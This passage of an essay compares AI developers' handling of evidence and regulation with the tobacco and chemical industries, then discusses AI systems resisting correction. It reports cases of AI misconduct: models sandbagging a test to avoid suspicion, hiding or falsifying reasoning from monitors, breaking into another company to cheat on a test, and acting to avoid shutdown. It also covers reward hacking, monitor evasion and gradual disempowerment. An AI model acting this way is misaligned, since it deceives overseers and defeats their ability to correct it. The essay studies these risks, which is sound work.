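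Their complaint about data is stronger. The grants did not come with records of how people use ChatGPT, which outside scientists cannot collect themselves. OpenAI has been more open than Meta was about some internal findings. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure whether ChatGPT made these users better or worse. To find out, researchers would have to follow such users over time and compare what the chatbot told them. Matias and Epps argue that OpenAI could give researchers secure access to the necessary records without waiting for regulators to require it.

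## AI developers and laws on advanced AI

The lawsuits against Meta and OpenAI concern people allegedly hurt by existing products. Legislators are also debating harms that more capable AI models could cause, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping their developers' control. Strict laws could cost the companies building these models a lot of money, so the companies have a motive to delay such laws, as lead and cigarette producers did. Yet some of the companies' leaders have asked for stricter laws than Congress has passed.

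### Industry money in AI research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the technology industry's funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. A large majority of the computer science professors they looked at, from four leading North American universities, had at some point worked for a big technology company or received money from one. They asked readers to imagine cigarette makers largely paying for a health policy conference on the effects of smoking.

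Companies also do much of the research themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

The companies therefore have the means to influence what scientists study, but these figures can't show that the funding has changed anyone's conclusions. A professor who once won a small award counts the same as one who spent years on a company's payroll. Measuring a funding effect would require a comparison like Barnes and Bero's on passive smoking.

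### Calls for more evidence

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that California's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had opposed the bill on similar grounds.

Casper and colleagues argue that demands like this can delay laws until long after people need them. They ask readers to guess the sources of three unlabelled quotations. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The others are from the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 and from a 1990 paper against action on climate change.

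The quotations are similar, but this proves little, because a statement that is an excuse in one case can be sound advice in another. By 1965, researchers had strong evidence that smoking killed people, whereas in 2024 no AI model had caused mass casualties.

Their better argument is that a government waiting for evidence depends on developers to volunteer it, since developers hold most of it and can decide what to publish. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on which technical choices had caused it. Developers may also avoid recording dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice to companies about the risk of engineers describing a design flaw in an email, which an opposing lawyer might later show to a jury.

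They therefore distinguish two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

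Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models, letting outsiders assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 by February 2025. The United States had adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

### The case for a high standard

The best-known call for evidence-based AI policy came from the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors in 2024. They wrote that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. In the meantime, they supported a registry, testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group did not say what regulators should do about any of these.

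Five of the 17 also had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article was later updated to note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they do not make the argument wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to acting on forecasts of catastrophe. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they argue that it isn't meaningful to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such record exists for superhuman AI.

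This is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise probability, but it doesn't make the probability low. Scientists also had to forecast the damage from CFCs before anyone could measure it. But the comparison also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the ozone forecast rested on chemical reactions that scientists could test in a laboratory, and forecasts of AI catastrophe have no equally solid basis.

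Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can justify postponing a ban, and Bommasani's group supported collecting more information. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the law should now force developers to provide it. Casper and colleagues call the burden of some extra paperwork "practically negligible", but this dismisses the burden too quickly, because a rule written early may require the wrong tests and use up the time of the people who could devise better ones. Even so, this would do much less harm than wrongly banning a useful product.

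### Counting the industry's tactics

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry steers or undermines the agencies meant to oversee it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to paying for research, and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

Researchers had chosen 25 of the articles from a collection about capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories about AI regulation, published around the time of three international AI summits. The two sets gave very different results.

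| | 25 articles from the collection | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles reporting lobbying | 10 | 2 |
| Articles reporting officials moving to or from industry | 6 | 4 |
| Articles with no mechanism | 0 | 11 |

The Reuters column is more useful, since nobody picked its stories because they showed capture. But the number of news stories about lobbying is a poor measure of how much companies lobby, because most lobbying happens in private.

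The categories are also hard to apply. Two people read each article, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They discussed the differences and dropped any labels they still disagreed on. Perfect agreement is unlikely with 27 options, but total disagreement on a third of the articles suggests that another team would have produced quite different counts.

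Birhane and colleagues found that companies and officials most often argued that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest came next. Someone can make any of these arguments without denying that AI is dangerous. The asbestos producers argued similarly in 1984, when they disputed who should regulate and how much risk was acceptable. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes laws.

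*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university comment of the same length cited nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

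If companies were trying to bury regulators in technical studies, we would expect the opposite results. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not a means of regulatory capture. They also think that citing so little evidence conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. That criticism would be fair for a company that did both, but their business category includes many kinds of firms, and they did not count reports that commenters attached as supplements.

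### Developers who ask for regulation

Before 2026, Anthropic also argued for delaying detailed laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. It thought detailed laws might impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. So it supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, and helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois. Legislators could use this information to write stricter rules once the risks were clearer.

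In June 2026, Amodei said that the time for stricter rules had come. The main reason was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding weaknesses in software made it a threat to banks and infrastructure. Amodei proposed that:

- outside experts must test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power
- the tests cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research
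- the government can block or reverse the release of a model that fails

Robert Kehoe and DuPont had also promised to change course if the evidence went against them. Kehoe never accepted that it had, and DuPont took 13 years to announce that it would stop making CFCs. Anthropic changed its position within about two years and asked for the government to have a power it could use against Anthropic's own products. This is evidence that Anthropic isn't following the older pattern.

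It is less impressive as a sacrifice because Anthropic already tests its models for several of these dangers, so the law would add less to its costs than to those of a less careful competitor. Amodei also attached a new condition, writing that AI might one day need controls more like those on nuclear materials but adding, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

In July, employees of several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI could soon improve faster than people can understand or control it. By the end of the month, 1,171 people had signed it, including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief AI scientist). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them, but did not ask for a pause.

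The signatories gave up little by signing, because the statement did not commit any company to slow down. They explained that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok, but would not leave by themselves, were in the same position. But an executive who simply wanted to keep going could give the same explanation.

By September, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. That July, an OpenAI system had broken into another company, Hugging Face, to find information that would help it cheat on a test. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly committed to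 the same idea.

If the companies keep this promise, it will be more useful than the statements, because an evaluator who works inside a company can notice when its public claims differ from what its staff know. Cigarette makers also promised in 1954 to cooperate closely with health officials, but they did not let those officials work inside their laboratories.

### Whether alarm is good for business

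Some critics think the warnings themselves are a sales tactic. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of this theory:

- Hype: an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough to run your business.
- Distraction: newspapers that write about extinction have less space for present harms, such as plagiarism and water use.
- Regulatory capture: if AI is so dangerous, the government should let only a few big companies build it.

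Alexander, a blogger who has long worried about dangerous AI, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as alarmed. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Others have risked money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million.

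Many of those academics have probably taken industry money at some point, by Abdalla and Abdalla's measure. But a critic who thinks the money leads scientists to play down AI's dangers cannot easily claim that it also leads them to exaggerate them.

Alexander's second reply is that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was worried about an arms race and hoped to get AI developers to cooperate.

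This is convincing evidence that Amodei is sincere. It doesn't settle whether the warnings help his company, because a sincere belief can also be profitable. Clarence Cook Little's views on heredity were sincere and still useful to the tobacco industry. Investors could likewise prefer founders who believe their product will be immensely powerful. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

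The capture theory is the easiest to check, because it predicts which rules a company will ask for. Amodei's tests would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt small developers, whereas a company trying to shut them out would want rules that were hardest on them. Growing competitors would eventually reach the threshold, though, and might find the tests harder to afford than Anthropic does. Amodei also suggested that the government might have to waive competition law so that American developers could agree on safety standards. Such an agreement might be necessary, but regulators would have to make sure the companies did not use it to fix prices or keep out rivals.

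The same proposal gives the distraction theory some support. It would let the government block a model only for one of the four listed dangers, so the government couldn't block a chatbot that flattered its users into delusions. But Amodei also proposed policies on job losses, which would hardly distract people from present worries.

Alexander adds that plots like these would be "incredibly dumb". Public fear can hurt the industry. In November 2026, voters voted against data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Rising electricity prices were one reason, so the result cannot show how much damage the companies' own warnings did.

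### Two sides with AI money

Developers and their investors also spent money on opposing sides of the 2026 American elections. Much of it went through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) describes three main networks.

| | Main sources of money | What it says it wants | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
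| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna | One federal law that overrides state AI laws | Lost three competitive races, won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for developers of the most capable models, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
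| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Candidates who stand up to the AI industry | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Leading the Future raised more than $140 million, including $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and $25 million from the Brockmans together. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Campaign records up to 6 November show only $27.9 million of spending by the industry's side, compared with $44.4 million by groups that wanted stricter rules. The records were still incomplete, so it isn't clear which side spent more.

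Leading the Future argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group's backers wanted to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who pushed for them. The group's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on advanced AI and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Anthropic had supported that law.

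A federal law that overrides state laws can be sensible, because a developer would otherwise have to follow 50 sets of rules. It can also weaken regulation if it is mild and blocks stronger rules, as the 1965 law on cigarette warnings did. The rules Leading the Future would accept in a federal law would indicate whether it wants to simplify regulation or avoid it.

Democrats won by large margins almost everywhere, and the candidates' parties explain most of the election results. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First backed four Democrats who won, but four of the five Republicans it backed lost. Republicans backed by Leading the Future also lost the competitive races, while a Democrat it supported in Florida won. Gage also warns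 that most of the ten candidates the third network helped defeat were Republicans in a bad year for their party.

The campaign still weakens the comparison with tobacco in one respect. Most of the big cigarette companies followed a joint strategy, and none spent tens of millions of dollars to elect people who would restrict cigarettes. AI developers disagree in public, so a legislator who hears one company call a rule unworkable can ask another whether that is true.

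### Congress after the election

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) argues that AI probably decided few votes outside local races, but that the election result made strong federal legislation much more likely. In Hashim's view, the new Democratic majorities have less need to compromise, and members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's money. Hashim expects a law in early 2027 with safety standards, compulsory tests and government approval for the most powerful models. Hashim made this prediction the day after the election, and President Trump would still have to sign the law.

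Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, before the election. Hashim expects the new law to be stronger than their bill and to override fewer state laws, which would give Leading the Future less of what it wants. Congress might even consider pausing data centre construction, or *strict liability*, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

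Hashim also expects AI companies to soften their opposition to avoid antagonising the new Congress. If they do, they will be following DuPont, which backed limits on CFCs in 1986 after concluding that regulation was coming anyway. A company's support for a law in 2027 will therefore be weaker evidence of its intentions than support in 2025 was.

### What employees say in private

Internal papers were the best evidence against the cigarette makers because they showed that company scientists accepted facts that spokesmen denied. Meta's internal research has raised similar questions. The same test for developers of advanced AI would be to compare what their employees believe with what their leaders say in public.

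*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

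Their leaders have been saying much the same in public. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI do what people intend, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Nobody at either company seems to be telling the public that these models are harmless while admitting to colleagues that they aren't.

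The evidence is incomplete. Mills relied on anonymous interviews, and two dozen people may not be typical of companies with thousands of employees. There is no archive of AI developers' internal papers like the tobacco industry's. A company can also be frank about a danger in general while hiding the results of a particular test, as DuPont did with the laboratory results that were its first warnings about C8. Outsiders know even less about an unreleased model than they did about C8, because C8 reached their drinking water.

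The employees mainly feared that executives would put profit before safety, and a public statement that AI is dangerous does not address that fear. OpenAI replied to Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security. The delay is the most useful part of either reply because it is an action the company took rather than one it might take.

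OpenAI's position is harder to interpret because its leaders have acted in conflicting ways. Its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* and its chief executive praised the idea of limits, while its president helped pay for a campaign against state laws. The leaders may simply disagree, but the company benefits from looking responsible whether or not limits become law.

A company that denies a risk leaves the public unable to judge whether it needs a law, whereas one that admits the risk and carries on gives legislators a reason to act. If they still don't act, manufactured doubt cannot be the whole explanation. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race: if they stop, less careful people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. A law that bound every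 developer might free them from that choice, but better evidence would not.

Admitting the risk does not justify imposing it on other people. Cigarette companies used the warning on the pack as a defence in court, and AI developers may one day use their own warnings the same way. That defence would be weak if the victims had never used the product, like the non-smoking wives in Hirayama's study.

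## AI systems that would lose from correction

Shareholders, governments and users have all gained from leaving a bad objective in place. An AI system could gain too, in the narrow sense that it would score better on its current objective if nobody changed that objective. This doesn't require a survival instinct or any other feeling.

Suppose a social media feed plans a year ahead to get as many clicks as possible. If its engineers are about to change its goal to users' well-being, it will end the year with fewer clicks, so any action that stops the engineers scores well on its current goal. Stuart Russell makes the same point with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The argument applies only to a system that plans ahead and can affect the people who correct it. A feed that only predicts which post a user will click next has no incentive to resist, because its calculation doesn't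 include next month or the engineers.

Even a system that plans ahead may have no reason to resist correction if it treats the correction as information about its own mistakes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this is the case.

### The off-switch game

The game has one robot and one human. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It moves first and has three options:

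- act at once, without giving the human a chance to object
- announce its plan and wait, while the human either allows the plan or switches the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows the plan's true value will allow it when it is good and block it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 on average.

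| How sure the robot is that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting for the human, and it loses a point if the human wrongly blocks one good plan in ten. With that human, waiting is no longer worthwhile once the robot is more than about 95% sure its plan is good.

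Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for a robot, waiting for a human who is always right is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out good or bad. It helps because the human's decision depends on the plan's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting would have no advantage, because lightning would stop good plans as often as bad ones.

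An AI system is sometimes right to resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a robot that is confident and wrong will use the same reasoning to conclude that it should resist correction too.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot that has no idea what people want is useless. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

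### A firm that counts only profit

A firm that counts only profit is like a robot that is certain of its goal, because a regulator's objection gives the firm no reason to change its own.

The firm has a reason to resist even a regulator who is always right. Suppose a product will earn 10 whether or not it is harmful, and there is a 20% chance that it is. A perfect regulator will ban it if it is harmful, so the firm's expected earnings fall from 10 to 8. The certain robot loses nothing by deferring to a perfect human, because its goal is also what is best for the human.

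Courts can change this by making firms pay for harm. If a harmful product costs the firm 30 in damages, its payoffs become +10 for a harmless product and −20 for a harmful one, the same as the uncertain robot's, and it gains by finding out about the harm before it starts selling. This incentive is weaker when damages come late. If they fall due 30 years later, as they might with asbestos, a firm that discounts at 10% a year values them at only about 1.7 today, so selling the harmful product is still worth 8.3.

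"The Off-Switch Game" leaves out manufactured doubt because it assumes the human knows what the AI's plan is worth. A firm or an AI system doesn't need to disable the off switch if it can persuade people not to press it.

### Does training produce reward-seeking?

Developers train a language model, partly by reinforcement learning with an automated *grader* that scores its work, whereas the game assumes they write a goal into it directly. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is known as *reward-seeking*. The two kinds of model look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

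Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies each of an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that forced it to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the work.

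| Share of attempts in which the model broke its promise | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues also tested choices that don't matter, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leaders. The results changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that training had simply made the model more responsive to whatever it had read.

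The results cover only the tasks tested, mostly coding, and these versions of o3 had not had the safety training that developers give a model before release. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, that did not find the effect. One course project on a different model is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

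### Why a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The idea resembles natural selection. Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.7 while the others earn 0.5. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the odds of reasoning about the grader rise by a factor of 1.4 per round. After five rounds, 84% of attempts include it.

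A trait can spread this way without causing the higher reward if it tends to occur alongside whatever does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked features of a model's internal activity during training on school mathematics. Features that initially went along with correct answers tended to become more common, and those that didn't tended to become less common, but this initial association did not predict exactly how much a feature changed.

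*Physics of RL*, which describes a toy model, suggests that varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick for sorting lists earns reward only on sorting problems, while working out what the grader rewards can help on every problem. Developers want varied training because it makes models more widely useful, so they may encourage reward-seeking without meaning to.

A model can seek reward without resisting correction. The late version of o3 became much more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who changed the reward could change the behaviour. But a reward-seeker would lose from a grader that was harder to fool, and its good behaviour might stop where it expected no grader. A model might also seek approval only to protect some other goal, for example by giving its developers no reason to modify it. That would be much closer to a firm defending its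 product. The measure used by Højmark and colleagues doesn't distinguish this from seeking approval for its own sake. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues recall in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that models have acted to avoid being shut down in some experiments.

### How evidence can vanish without a campaign

Penalising a model for breaking rules can teach it to break them without getting caught. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses a model that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. Suppose honest work earns 6, a forbidden shortcut earns 10 and getting caught loses 20. If the monitor catches one shortcut in ten, the shortcut earns 8 on average, so training favours it. Training would favour honest work only if the monitor caught more than one in five, and Baum warns that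 further training can make the model better at evading the monitor. DuPont's fine over C8 had a similar weakness, because it was small compared with what the company earned from products that depended on the chemical.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to notice cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

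Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If the 26% applies to shortcuts overall, the number that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

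Under the penalty, the model could score better by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Shortcuts still earned reward on the task, so the second could score higher. Nobody at Google wanted this, and the model need not have intended to deceive anyone, so it was not manufactured doubt by the definition used for the industrial cases. But it left less evidence on record, the same effect Brown & Williamson's lawyer had wanted.

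Ordinary test scores may not reveal the problem either. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that a model's normal performance score could hold steady or improve while a hidden shortcut became more common. Some models also hide shortcuts on purpose. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained answers it wasn't supposed to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

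These results also make encouraging findings harder to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models may have improved, but the finding could also mean that they have become better at hiding their cheating.

### AI systems that help judge AI systems

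Developers increasingly use one AI model to test another before release. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to look for bad behaviour they had planted in other models. Their first two reward schemes failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

Both faults could exaggerate danger, whereas industry-sponsored research usually plays it down. An AI auditor's errors depend on what its developers reward, so a developer who rewarded clean reports could get too many of them. Rosu and Wang fixed much of the problem by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including harmless models in training. Their auditor correctly cleared harmless models more than 99% of the time and matched the overall performance of a much larger model.

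That repair was possible because Rosu and Wang had planted the faults and knew the right answers. With a new model, nobody knows in advance what is wrong with it. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AI systems may produce work that looks good without being good, and compares an advanced version of this to a Potemkin village. If the work were safety research, people might trust later models because of results that earlier models had made to look convincing.

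Kehoe's laboratory dominated research on lead, so his mistaken baseline survived until Patterson checked it. AI safety research would have the same weakness if closely related models did most of it. The models could share a blind spot without coordinating or having any stake in the outcome. It would help to use auditors from different developers and to have people repeat a sample of the work by hand.

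### Institutions that depend on AI

Correction could also become difficult because people have come to rely on AI. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, made this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error is better at reaching goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than the goals behind them, such as less crime. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap. He thinks people will notice the failures and choose better measures for a while, but that this job will eventually become too complex for them and they will hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable.

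At that point, Christiano writes, large attempts at reform will face opposition from "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". He compares the early stages to corporate lobbying against the public interest. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily, and many people would be getting richer, so people could honestly disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

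In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees and being unable to undo it, partly because they would have nobody else to do the work and partly because the AI workforce could stop them. The first reason applies even if no AI system resists. For example, a hospital that had replaced its records staff with AI could find it impractical to switch the system off.

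*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence over their main institutions through many small decisions to use AI, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill those roles, that incentive would weaken. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI would also have a much stronger reason to avoid restricting it than the British government had with tobacco, because tobacco duty supplied only part of its revenue.

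This is a forecast, and the evidence for it is mostly analogy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption would give people time to notice what they were losing. Institutions can also limit their dependence by keeping trained staff and testing whether they can work without the system. Users' protests over the removal of GPT-4o were a small example of attachment to a model delaying its withdrawal, but OpenAI eventually retired it.

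### Where the comparison with firms fails

There is no record of AI models lobbying legislators or paying scientists to dispute a harm. The evidence against cigarette makers comes from what they did over decades, while much of the evidence on AI models comes from artificial tests, early versions or small training runs. The evidence on AI models shows that some of the conditions for resistance to correction can arise, but not that released models have delayed any law.

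People can also examine a model in ways that no court could examine a company. Højmark and colleagues compared copies of the same model that held different beliefs about the grader. No court could compare copies of DuPont that held different beliefs about juries. Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, this monitoring found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model's text never mentioned it. This partly addresses the problem Google found, because a model that stops writing about shortcuts may still show signs of them internally.

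Developers can retrain a model, while a legislature can only change a firm's incentives. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI have studied training that rewards truthfulness and *corrigibility*, the willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations. If such training works, it could produce a system that accepts revision, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of improvement requires. But a reward-seeking model could learn which situations developers check and behave well only in those. Baum raises the same worry about models that can tell safety training from ordinary work.

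A model's developer has the most power to inspect and retrain it, but may itself profit from leaving it unchanged. Outsiders can do some of this with open models such as Olmo 3, but for most of the strongest models they need the developer's permission or a law that gives them access.
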